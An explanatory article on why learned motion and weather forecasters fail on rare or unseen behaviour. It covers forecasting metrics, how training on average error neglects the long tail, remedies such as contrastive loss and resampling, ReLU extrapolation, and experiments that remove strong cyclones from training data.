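# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned forecasting models: why rare behaviours fail and how to test for it

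## What a learned forecaster does, and what counts as out of distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to stay accurate on cases that differ from its training data. A learned forecaster is a model that people fit to recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes past observations and returns one or more predicted futures. Such models now forecast the movements of road users for automated cars, the weather up to about two weeks ahead, and time series such as electricity demand. Their average accuracy is often very good. But most recordings show ordinary behaviour, and people need forecasts most when behaviour is unusual, such as when a driver cuts across traffic or a storm grows stronger than any in the data.

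### From a recorded past to several futures

An automated car is about to drive straight across a junction. An oncoming van, travelling at 10 metres per second, may carry on or turn left across the car's path. The car's software has the recent positions of the van and everyone else nearby, and a map of lanes, crossings and stop lines. From these, a motion forecaster (also called a trajectory predictor) computes K possible paths for the van. Each path is a list of future positions, with a weight for how probable the path is. K is six in the public competition that the robotaxi company Waymo runs on its Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such forecaster, describes the competition's task as using one second of history to predict six weighted paths covering the next eight seconds.

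The model needs to predict several paths because the van's past movement is consistent with more than one future. A model that predicted only one path could lower its average error by choosing one halfway between going straight and turning, which no driver would take.

A weather forecaster does a similar job, but its input is the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid at one moment. Its output is the same grid some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input and repeats the step, so a model with a twelve-hour step reaches fifteen days in thirty steps. Any errors in the output become part of the next input, so after enough steps the input may be a state that no real atmosphere ever had, even if the forecast began in familiar weather.

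In weather forecasting, the equivalent of the K paths is an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread expresses uncertainty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles of about 50 forecasts each on tropical cyclones. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the forecasts in IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF, split into distinct clusters of storm positions a few days ahead. Their average would have been as misleading as the halfway path for the van.

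### Measuring the error

Suppose the forecaster returns three paths for the van, and the van then turns left. The positions below are in metres from the van's position at the time of the forecast. The first number is the distance to the right, and the second is the distance straight ahead.

| Path | Weight | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Errors (m) | Mean error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
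| What the van did | – | (0, 10) | (−3, 18) | (−9, 22) | – | – |
| Straight on | 0.7 | (0, 10) | (0, 22) | (0, 34) | 0, 5, 15 | 6.7 |
| Left turn | 0.2 | (0, 10) | (−3, 17) | (−9, 20.5) | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Braking | 0.1 | (0, 8) | (0, 14) | (0, 14) | 2, 5, 12 | 6.3 |

The two standard measures keep only the best path. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the smallest mean error among the K paths, and the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the smallest error at the last time step. For one road user, the definitions that Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, published with WOMD reduce to

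$$\text{minADE}=\min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t-s^k_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k \lVert \hat{s}_T-s^k_T\rVert,$$

where ŝ is the true position, sᵏ the position on path k, and T the number of steps. Here minADE is 0.8 m and minFDE is 1.5 m, both from the left turn.

Those numbers make the forecast look better than it was. The forecaster gave 70% of its weight to a path that ended 15 m from the van, and neither measure reflects this. Ettinger and colleagues also found that minADE keeps falling as a model submits more paths, regardless of their weights. One partial remedy is brier-minFDE, which penalises a low weight p on the best path by adding (1 − p)² to the score. In the example the penalty is 0.64, which raises the score to 2.14.

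The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the truth. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the other large public dataset of recorded traffic, sets the limit at 2 m, so the van counts as a hit. WOMD's limits vary with speed and time, and are separate for sideways and lengthways errors, because being in the wrong lane differs from being slightly late in the right one. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes too close to the path another road user actually took. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) sets this distance at 0.25 m. A low collision rate means that the model rarely predicts paths that run into other road users, but it doesn't measure whether the model would foresee a real crash.

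For ensembles the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the single thing that happened. One way to write it is

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}\,|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|,$$

where y is the observed value and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average error of the members. The second gives credit for spread. If three members forecast winds of 20, 24 and 28 m/s and the wind turns out to be 30, the average error is 6 and the credit about 1.8, for a CRPS of 4.2. A lone forecast of 24 would score 6, its plain absolute error. Lower is better, and an ensemble cannot win by spreading its members everywhere, because the first term then grows faster than the credit.

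Benchmarks report all of these as averages over a test set. Measures that cover only the worst or most dangerous cases are a separate subject.

### Why a random split tests more of the same

Developers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They set the test set aside until the end and use it to compute the reported score. Wilson and colleagues divided Argoverse 2 at random, with 80% of the scenes for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

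A random split gives each part of the data the same mix of scenes, apart from chance differences. Researchers call a test set with the same mix as the training data in-distribution. Such a test catches a model that has only memorised its training scenes. But its score carries over to the road only if training, validation and deployment data are independent draws from one distribution. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes this assumption as pervading all of machine learning and says it seldom holds in practice.

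Keeping the test answers secret does not make a test out of distribution. Competition organisers hold the answers on a protected server, which stops people from tuning a model to them, but *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) points out that the hidden scenes still share the training scenes' sensors, map format, post-processing, places and selection rules. Results from Navarro and colleagues suggest that a random split adds little difficulty. They divided about 45,000 WOMD scenes uniformly at random and trained five forecasters, whose average displacement errors were less than 1% higher on the test part than on the validation part.

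Rare cases are as rare in a random test set as they are in the full dataset. Argoverse 2 has about 25,000 test scenes, so a manoeuvre that appears in one scene in a thousand would appear in about 25 of them. If the model's error on those scenes is ten times its error elsewhere, the overall average rises by only 0.9%, which is too little for anyone to notice.

### What "out of distribution" means

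Write x for everything the forecaster receives (the past and the map) and y for the future. The training data come from some joint distribution p(x, y), which splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor is how often each situation occurs, and the second is what tends to happen next in that situation. A test set is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution q(x, y) that gives substantial probability to cases that are rare or absent under p. Either factor can differ between p and q.

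If only p(x) changes, familiar situations occur in new proportions, or situations appear that hardly occurred before. For example, the van might drive in a town where far more traffic turns left at junctions. The training data contain few left turns, but the answers recorded for them are still correct.

If p(y | x) changes, the same past is followed by different behaviour. Suppose the van is first in line at a red light, facing the automated car, and its driver wants to turn left. In most American cities the driver will wait after the light turns green and let oncoming traffic through, but in Pittsburgh an informal custom lets the first left-turning driver go ahead. A forecaster trained elsewhere will be wrong there, and ten times as much data from elsewhere would make it more confident in the wrong forecast. Rearranging data from a single place with a single custom cannot expose this failure.

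The second factor can change for a learned weather model even though the physics of the atmosphere does not, because the model's input grid leaves out things that matter, such as the heat stored deep in the ocean. If those change, the same input can be followed by different weather. Malinin and colleagues report that the data of a commercial weather service drift over time.

In practice, the two kinds of change occur together. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests methods for detecting shifts and groups the shifts by cause, into environmental ones (weather, city, time of day) and ones in motion behaviour. These groups don't correspond to the two factors, since a new city brings both new junctions and new habits.

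Researchers usually report how much worse a model does out of distribution as the OOD gap, the percentage by which its error on the OOD test set exceeds its in-distribution error. Malinin and colleagues trained models to predict air temperature using data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, then tested them on snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The root mean square error of a single model rose from 1.60 to 2.60 °C, a gap of a little over 60%. The gap alone doesn't show how much of this increase is due to the training data, because temperatures in a polar spring could be harder to predict for any model, including one trained on polar springs.

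Whether a scene is OOD also depends on how it is described. No two traffic scenes match in every detail, so every test scene is new in some way, and someone has to decide which details count. Navarro and colleagues ranked the same WOMD scenes once by the number of irrelevant road users and once by a safety score, and withheld the top 15% each time. The two test sets overlapped by 1%.

### Rare, hard and unseen

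A case is rare if it seldom occurs in the data, hard if its future is difficult to predict from its past, and unseen if the training data contain nothing like it. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse. A van that swerves over the central reservation after a tyre bursts is probably all three.

U-turns are rare but not especially hard to forecast. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) counted types of movement in WOMD, Argoverse 2 and the smaller nuScenes dataset. Straight paths made up 54% to 68% of movements, and very few were U-turns. The researchers trained the same forecaster twice, once on nuScenes alone and once on all three datasets together, which is about sixty times as much data. Its error on left U-turns, measured by brier-minFDE, fell from 5.17 to 2.10, slightly below its average of 2.27 over all movements. The nuScenes test data must contain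 few U-turns, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the size of the drop suggests that the high error came mostly from a shortage of examples.

The scene with the van at the junction, by contrast, is common in every city but hard to forecast. If the driver has not yet braked or signalled, the past does not show which path the van will take, and even the best possible forecaster could only assign sensible probabilities to both.

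To rank cases by hardness without relying on the model under test, Feng and colleagues use Kalman difficulty. A Kalman filter estimates the current motion from noisy positions; the linear version extends that motion into the future, with no map and no other road users. The difficulty of a case is the filter's final error:

$$\text{Kalman difficulty}=\lVert \hat{s}_T-s^{\text{Kalman}}_T\rVert.$$

The filter extends the van's path in a straight line at 10 m/s to (0, 30), but the van ended at (−9, 22), so the difficulty is the 12 m between those points. Feng and colleagues found that, over six-second futures, about 24% of paths in WOMD had a difficulty of up to 10, compared with roughly 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. The measure takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for the shape of the road. A car following a bend therefore scores as difficult, though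 any forecaster with a map can handle it.

People tend to forget that a scene can be absent from training and still be easy to forecast. The training data may contain no horse-drawn carriages, for example, but if one holds its lane at a steady pace, extending its past motion gives a roughly correct forecast. Navarro and colleagues tested forecasters on scenes withheld from training because their road layouts were unlike the rest. These were mostly long straight corridors. A small baseline network that receives only the target's past motion did slightly better on them than on the junction-filled scenes it had trained on, with minFDE falling by 4.6%, although its miss rate rose. The four full forecasters, which also receive the map and data on other road users, did worse on the withheld scenes, even though driving there is if anything simpler. Their minFDE rose by between 7.6% and 36.6%, but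 their absolute errors were still far lower than the baseline's.

So we can't tell how well a model will do on a test set just from whether the set is labelled out of distribution. Malinin and colleagues argue more generally that a model can be accurate on some shifted data and do badly on rare cases within its training distribution.

### What the public datasets contain, and what they lack

WOMD contains 574 hours of data from six American cities, divided into about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds and sampled ten times a second. Developers cut these segments into nine-second windows, 1.1 million of them according to *MotionLM*. The windows overlap, so the number of examples overstates the variety of the data. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds, also from six American cities. Each scene has five seconds of past and six of future.

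Neither dataset is intended to be a representative sample of driving. Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close encounters and hard accelerations, and they chose the road users to predict with a bias against steady straight motion. Those road users account for only about 7% of the recorded paths, according to *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022). Wilson and colleagues scored each path in their recordings for how interesting it was and kept those with high scores. "In-distribution" for these datasets therefore means similar to a curated collection that is more eventful than ordinary driving.

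Many uneventful scenes remain in WOMD after curation. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recording car never moves in 20% of the dataset's slices, and that 30% of the opening frames have no other road user within 10 m. Dangerous situations are orders of magnitude rarer. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's later dataset of unusual situations, an automated search flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it covered, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. The largest remaining groups were junctions, debris on the road and pedestrians. These are awkward situations, but most are not crashes.

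Ettinger and colleagues did not search for collisions, and a wider search might have found almost none. At an hour of driving a day, 574 hours is about nineteen months for one person, and most people go much longer than that between crashes. The sensors also follow dozens of other road users, which somewhat raises the chance of recording a crash. Still, *RCG* (Stoler et al., 2025) describes a near-absence of safety-critical events in such datasets, and the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that near-misses and extreme cut-ins are scarce too. Researchers who want real crashes turn to dashcam and surveillance footage, where annotation quality varies.

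The standard training dataset for learned weather models is ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940. ECMWF produces this kind of dataset, called a reanalysis, by running a physics-based model and correcting it with past observations. ERA5 contains many storms, but Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate from climate simulations that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points, and violent cyclones are a small part of that. Before a record storm happens, the data contain nothing as strong for that place. ERA5 also understates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model could reproduce it perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak.

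## How training on average error neglects rare behaviour

A shortage of rare cases in the data affects a forecaster through its training. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how far the forecasts are from the recorded futures. The loss is an average over all N training cases:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

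Here θ stands for the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) for the forecast in case i, yᵢ for what happened, and ℓ for the error on that one case. If a share π of the cases are rare, the same average can be written as

$$L=(1-\pi)\,L_{\text{common}}+\pi\,L_{\text{rare}},$$

where each term on the right contains the average loss within its group. The rare group's influence on training therefore shrinks in proportion to its share of the data.

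### Five centimetres against four metres

Suppose 99% of the training cases show cars keeping their lane and 1% show cars cutting in. The model's average error is 1 m on the lane-keeping cases and 8 m on the cut-ins.

| Change to the model | Lane-keeping error (m) | Cut-in error (m) | Average (m) | Fall in average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 | 1.07 | – |
| Slightly better lane-keeping | 0.95 | 8 | 1.0205 | 0.0495 |
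| Cut-in error halved | 1.00 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.04 |

At these proportions, a metre of error on cut-ins adds as much to the average as a centimetre on lane-keeping. Improving lane-keeping predictions by 5 cm, when they are already accurate, therefore lowers the average more than improving cut-in predictions by 4 m, even though cut-ins are the cases that matter for safety. If a parameter change halved the cut-in error but made lane-keeping 5 cm worse, the average would rise, and training would move away from that change.

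Which improvement lowers the loss more depends on the choice of ℓ. Squaring the errors gives large errors more weight. If every case within a group has the same error, halving the cut-in error lowers the squared loss by 0.48, while the lane-keeping gain lowers it by only about 0.10, so the order reverses. Squaring also causes a problem when the same past can lead to more than one future.

### One forecast for several futures

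Take a single past x, and let μ be the average of all the futures Y that can follow it, weighted by how likely they are. This is the conditional mean. The expected squared error of a single forecast c splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert c-Y\rVert^2\mid x\big]=\lVert c-\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Y-\mu\rVert^2\mid x\big].$$

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = μ.

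Suppose 90% of the cars with a given past go straight and 10% end up 10 m to the left. A forecast c metres to the left has an expected squared error of 0.9c² + 0.1(10 − c)². Its derivative, 2c − 2, is zero at c = 1, so the best single forecast is 1 m to the left, where no car goes. Its expected squared error is 9, against 10 for a forecast of straight on. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case, in which the futures form two well-separated groups and the mean falls between them, where the probability is low. The dispute over record-breaking weather concerns the same property of squared error.

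If the error is the plain distance instead of its square, the best single forecast is straight on, with an average error of 1 m, and the left turn has no effect on that forecast.

### Training only the best path

Motion forecasters avoid the halfway path by predicting K paths and training only the closest one. For each training case, the model computes all K paths, the training program finds the path nearest to the recorded future, and only that path's error enters the loss:

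$$\ell=\min_k\lVert y-s^k\rVert^2.$$

Researchers call this winner-takes-all training. In the example, two paths are enough to bring the loss to zero, because one can go straight and the other can turn left. A separate loss term trains the weights by rewarding the model for putting a high weight on the path that turned out to be closest.

Rupprecht and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, each prediction is the mean of the futures closer to it than to any other prediction. So best-of-K training still averages futures, but within smaller groups. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that K-means, a standard method for sorting points into K clusters around their means, works the same way.

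A model that predicts several paths can still leave a rare manoeuvre without one. Suppose a car may keep its speed, brake gently and end 4 m further back, or turn and end 10 m to the left of where it would otherwise have been. A fraction π of cars turn, the other two futures are equally common, and the model has two paths. If both paths go to the straight futures, the turn adds about 100π to the expected squared error, measured from the nearer path. If one path covers the turn, the other lies midway between the straight futures, 2 m from each, and the expected squared error is 4(1 − π). When 1% of cars turn, the error is about 1 in the first case and about 4 in the second. The turn gets a path only when more than about 4% of cars turn.

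A third path would solve the problem here, but real drivers differ continuously in speed and position, so a model can always lower its loss a little by placing another path among the common futures. Wu and colleagues examined forecasters that produce 64 candidate paths and found that many of the paths covered a single manoeuvre, such as driving on. This also makes the weights misleading, because when a likely manoeuvre is spread over twenty paths, each path gets only a small share of the weight. For Wayformer, one of these forecasters, keeping the five paths with the highest weights gave a minFDE of 8.29 m on nuScenes. Grouping all 64 into five clusters and using their weighted means gave 3.05 m, without retraining. On WOMD the same step cut minFDE from 10.99 to 4.97 m, although the miss rate rose from 0.70 to 0.76. A model may thus produce a path for a manoeuvre that the software then discards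 when it picks the few paths to pass on.

In theory, best-of-K training with very many paths should overrepresent rare futures. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied models that draw their paths at random from a learned distribution. They derived that, for a large number of draws, the distribution with the lowest loss is approximately proportional to the square root of the true density. If the straight and left-turning futures are equally spread out, shares of 90% and 10% would become 75% and 25%, and a future with a 1% share would get about 9%. They checked this optimum numerically on a one-dimensional bell curve. A similar calculation in n dimensions gives the power n/(n + 1), which is a square root only when n = 1, so the boost is probably smaller for whole paths. *Distribution Preserving Multiple Hypotheses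 Prediction for Uncertainty Modeling* (2021) reports a related effect for a fixed set of predictions trained with squared error, where the share of the data that each prediction covers differs by orders of magnitude, so some cover very few cases.

Actual training may not reach that optimum. If the initial predictions are far from the data, one of them can be the closest in every case, and the others never receive an update. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave the closest prediction 95% of the weight in the loss and divided the remaining 5% among the rest. The problem persists in some newer models. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that winner-takes-all training often produces near-duplicate paths and leaves plausible futures uncovered. By contrast, *SimpliHuMoN* (2026), a paper on predicting human body movement, reports that each of its model's six outputs was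 the best one in about a sixth of cases. No output was idle, but outputs can be used equally often across a dataset without rare movements having an output of their own.

### When the average does no harm

The arithmetic of the cut-ins assumes that the model has to trade one group against the other. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, it doesn't. The expected loss is

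$$L=\int p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid x\big]\,dx,$$

and a fully flexible model can choose its forecast for each x separately. The frequency p(x) multiplies the error at that x without changing which forecast makes the error smallest. Rupprecht and colleagues use this step in their proof. A past that occurs once in a million cases gets the best possible forecast, just like one that occurs every second, as long as "best" means best according to the chosen loss. With squared error and a single path, that is still the conditional mean.

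A model trained on average error neglects rare behaviour only if at least one of four other conditions also holds: the rare cases are too few to learn from, the model has too little capacity to fit everything, the inputs are ambiguous, or the optimisation stopped before reaching the minimum.

There is good evidence that training data contains too few examples of rare behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that adding data greatly reduced error on U-turns, though the extra data contained more of everything, not only U-turns.

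Limited capacity looks less important, at least for large forecasters. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, tested this with QCNet, a widely used forecaster. They identified the WOMD training cases on which it did worst, added synthetic variations of them, and trained it further without changing the network. On the training scenes themselves, the average minADE on the worst 1% fell from 7.38 to 2.29 m, and the average over all cases fell from 0.374 to 0.272 m. The network evidently had enough capacity to reduce both errors. A small network designed to run in a car with little compute might not, and this test didn't include one.

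On validation scenes, the same method reduced the error on the worst 1% by 29%, from 4.81 to 3.43 m, compared with 69% on the training scenes. Much of the improvement therefore didn't carry over to new cases, as we would expect if the network had too few distinct examples to learn from.

The experiment is also the best evidence for incomplete optimisation. A later round of training lowered the average error on the first round's own scenes by more than a quarter, which suggests that the first round had not reached the lowest error possible. This inference isn't certain, because the training loss differs somewhat from minADE. Some of the shortfall is deliberate, since developers stop training early to prevent a model from memorising its data.

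More data and better optimisation don't remove ambiguity. If a driver signals and drifts towards the line before cutting in, the input is rare but the outcome is fairly clear. But when a driver cuts in without warning, the input is ordinary and the outcome is rare, so even the best possible forecaster would give that outcome a small weight. Zhou and colleagues add that each recorded scene contains only one of its possible futures, so the model isn't trained on the alternatives side by side. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) show a real example in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, in which a pedestrian unexpectedly turned back and went left. Their method failed on this case, and they conclude that such behaviour is very hard for any method to model.

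### Hard cases scattered among easy ones

Makansi and colleagues describe their paper as the first analysis of the long tail in this kind of forecasting. They began by plotting a histogram of Kalman difficulty for the cases in ETH-UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings that people considered challenging because the scenes are crowded. Most cases were easy, meaning that extending the motion in a straight line works well, and the difficult ones formed a long, thin tail. A good average score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles pedestrians who have to avoid each other.

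The researchers then looked at how a trained network represents these cases. The network was Trajectron++, an existing forecaster that Makansi and colleagues had modified to use a form of best-of-K training. Before a network produces a forecast, it turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and inputs with similar lists tend to get similar forecasts. They projected these representations onto a flat map and found the hard cases scattered among the easy ones without any structure. One hard case, in which a pedestrian walked with a group and followed another group, lay next to easy cases that looked similar and far from another hard case with the same social pattern. The network gave it much the same forecast as its easy neighbours, in which nobody was following a group, so the forecast was wrong.

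They concluded that when hard cases are isolated, the network can't learn what they have in common, so it applies shortcuts learned from the easy majority. This is plausible, but a two-dimensional map distorts distances, and the detailed comparison covers only a few cases. Changing the representation and checking whether the forecasts improved was a stronger test.

To do so, they added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of chosen cases together and pushes others apart. For case i with representation zᵢ, it is

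$$\ell_i^{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where Pᵢ contains the other cases in the current training batch whose Kalman difficulty is close to that of case i, and τ is a constant. The fraction is large when cases of similar difficulty have similar representations. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this one. With the contrastive loss alone, all the hard cases collapsed onto the same spot and the network lost the information it needed to forecast.

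Makansi and colleagues compared this with the standard remedies for unbalanced data. Resampling shows the network rare cases more often. Reweighting multiplies their errors in the loss, either by the inverse of their frequency or by a formula based on the "effective number" of examples. The table gives minFDE over all cases and then over the 1% with the highest Kalman difficulty. The first two datasets show traffic from above, with errors in metres. The last two show it from a car's camera, with errors measured in the image. The models tested on Waymo's recordings were trained only on nuScenes.

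| Dataset | Usual loss | Resampling | Reweighting, inverse frequency | Reweighting, effective number | Contrastive loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.32 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 1.22 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.32 / 0.71 |
| nuScenes, from above | 0.32 / 1.02 | 0.37 / 1.33 | 0.58 / 1.67 | 0.60 / 1.71 | 0.30 / 0.85 |
| nuScenes, camera | 7.10 / 36.16 | 10.20 / 21.62 | 14.47 / 16.20 | 16.54 / 15.46 | 7.04 / 27.49 |
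| Waymo, camera | 6.39 / 27.32 | 10.48 / 19.69 | 14.00 / 16.44 | 17.43 / 18.79 | 6.49 / 24.09 |

The contrastive loss lowered the error on the hardest 1% by 12% to 24% and left the average error almost unchanged. This required no new recordings, so the usual training had left some information in the data unused. But the result was sensitive to λ. On ETH-UCY, the error on the hardest 1% was 0.71 m at λ = 50 but 0.97 m at λ = 100, which is worse than without the contrastive loss.

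Resampling raised the average error by 16% to 66%, and reweighting by 75% to 173%. On the camera datasets, they reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by more than the contrastive loss did, but made ordinary forecasts much worse. On the nuScenes data viewed from above, all three methods increased the error even on the hard cases.

Makansi and colleagues blame overfitting. Showing the network ten cut-ins a hundred times each doesn't give it any new cut-ins. Weighting by Kalman difficulty is probably a second cause, because that difficulty depends on the future as well as the past. The weights therefore change how likely each future appears to be after the same past. If 90% of cars with the same past go straight and 10% end 10 m to the left, inverse-frequency weights make the two outcomes count equally. The best single forecast under squared error then moves from 1 m to 5 m left, which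 is much worse for the 90%. Weights that depended only on the past would not have this effect.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later researchers have mostly changed how they define the tail, since a case that is hard for a Kalman filter need not be rare, or hard for a neural network. The original results on ETH-UCY suggest this too. The modified Trajectron++ had a lower error on the hardest 1% (0.87 m) than on the hardest 2% (1.13 m), so the filter's ranking didn't match the network's. Park and colleagues make the same criticism and rank cases by the forecaster's own error. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also does this, separately for each model. *CDKFormer* (2025) uses the square root of difficulty times rarity, and *SAIL* (2026) uses prediction error, collision risk and the state of the vehicle. *LongComp* (2025) still uses Kalman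 difficulty, as a reasonable approximation of how hard a case is to predict, and averages it over groups of similar situations before choosing which groups to withhold from training.

The ranking affects how well each remedy appears to work. In *AMD*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the remedies on ETH-UCY, defining the hardest 1% as the cases with the largest prediction errors. On these cases, the modified Trajectron++ has a minFDE of 2.54 m, almost three times the figure under the Kalman ranking. The contrastive loss reduces it by 8%, to 2.33 m, whereas Makansi and colleagues had found a reduction of 18%. Resampling reduces it further, to 2.17 m, but raises the average from 0.32 to 0.47 m, which confirms the earlier finding. Reweighting hardly changes either number, whereas it made results much worse in the original table. On nuScenes, the contrastive loss looks better than before,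 reducing the error on the hardest 1% by 36%.

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger datasets. With QCNet, the contrastive loss reduced minADE on the worst 1% by 14% on WOMD and 12% on Argoverse 2, and the average minFDE improved or stayed level. With MTR, a second forecaster, it reduced minADE on the worst 1% by 12% on WOMD. A separate team thus obtained roughly the original benefit on networks and data that Makansi and colleagues had not used. Newer training methods for the tail have since achieved larger reductions.

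Resampling also lowered the error on the worst 1% in these tests, by 9% to 11%. It again raised the average error, but only by 2% to 5%, far less than in the 2021 result. One possible explanation is that larger datasets contain more distinct hard cases, so repeating them leads to less memorisation. Another is that Park and colleagues chose the cases to repeat by the network's error instead of the filter's. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

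## Forecasting an event stronger than any in the training data

Reweighting and resampling can't help with a kind of event that is missing from the training data. Unlimited data and a fully flexible model don't help either, because they guarantee a good forecast only where p(x) is above zero. If p(x) is zero, the error at x has no effect on the loss, so two models can have the same training loss and give very different forecasts at x. The model a developer gets depends on the network's design and the training algorithm.

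Climate scientists call a weather event a gray swan if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. A learned weather model can forecast one only if something it learned from other weather still holds for the stronger event.

### A straight line beyond the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. With one input and one layer of units, the network computes

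$$f(x)=b+\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_jx+c_j).$$

Each unit switches on or off at a single value of x, where its weighted sum crosses zero. Between neighbouring switching points no unit changes state, so f is a sum of straight lines and therefore straight. The number of units is finite, so there is a last switching point, and beyond it f continues in a straight line. Further layers add more straight pieces, but the number of pieces remains finite.

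Suppose the truth is y = x² and the training data cover only x from 0 to 1. Four units can fit the curve roughly, with straight pieces that meet it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The last piece has a slope of 1.75, so at x = 2 the network predicts 2.75, where the truth is 4. With more units the pieces get shorter, and the last slope approaches 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1. In the ideal case of a perfect fit between 0 and 1, continued at that slope, the prediction at x = 2 is

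$$1+2\times(2-1)=3.$$

At x = 3 it is 5, where the truth is 9.

More data between 0 and 1 can't reduce this error, because the fit there is already perfect. A single example at x = 2 could, so having few examples is different in practice from having none. Even if that example had a tiny weight in the loss, bending the line towards it would lower the loss, and a network with enough units would eventually fit it.

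The finite number of pieces guarantees only that the line eventually becomes straight, so a real network might still bend somewhere beyond the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin, and that the remaining difference in slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments, networks of various depths and widths became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. The networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued linear functions correctly when the training data covered every direction, but could fail if one input had been constant or always positive in training.

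The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. For other kinds of unit, Xu and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments, in which a network extrapolated well when its units resembled the function it had to learn. The theorem doesn't cover the large networks in weather models, which process many variables at once and repeatedly take their own output as input. It does explain why a very accurate fit to familiar cases is no evidence of accuracy on stronger ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether weather models fail on stronger events.

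### Removing the strongest cyclones

A weather model might do better than the toy example because weak and strong cyclones obey the same physics. It could learn the relations between wind, pressure and moisture from weak storms and apply them to strong ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing strong storms from a model's training data and then using the model to forecast them.

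They used FourCastNet, a learned model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid in six-hour steps. The training data came from ERA5 for 1979 to 2015. Each training example starts from a snapshot of the whole globe, so the researchers couldn't cut out a storm and keep the rest. They removed every snapshot in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. The lower the pressure at its centre, the stronger the cyclone, and in ERA5 this threshold roughly separates Category 3–5 cyclones from weaker ones. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data:

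| Version | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Intensify strongly, though somewhat too weakly |
| Random removal | 25%, none with a strong cyclone | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% with or just before a strong cyclone | Barely get below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Only those with strong cyclones there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |
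| None in the North Atlantic | Only those with strong cyclones there | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

The version with random removals is a control. It has the same size and seasonal mix as the version without strong cyclones, so a difference between the two can't come from having less data. The researchers trained five models on each version, 25 in total, from different random starting weights. They couldn't save time by adjusting an existing FourCastNet, because it would already have learned from the storms they wanted to exclude.

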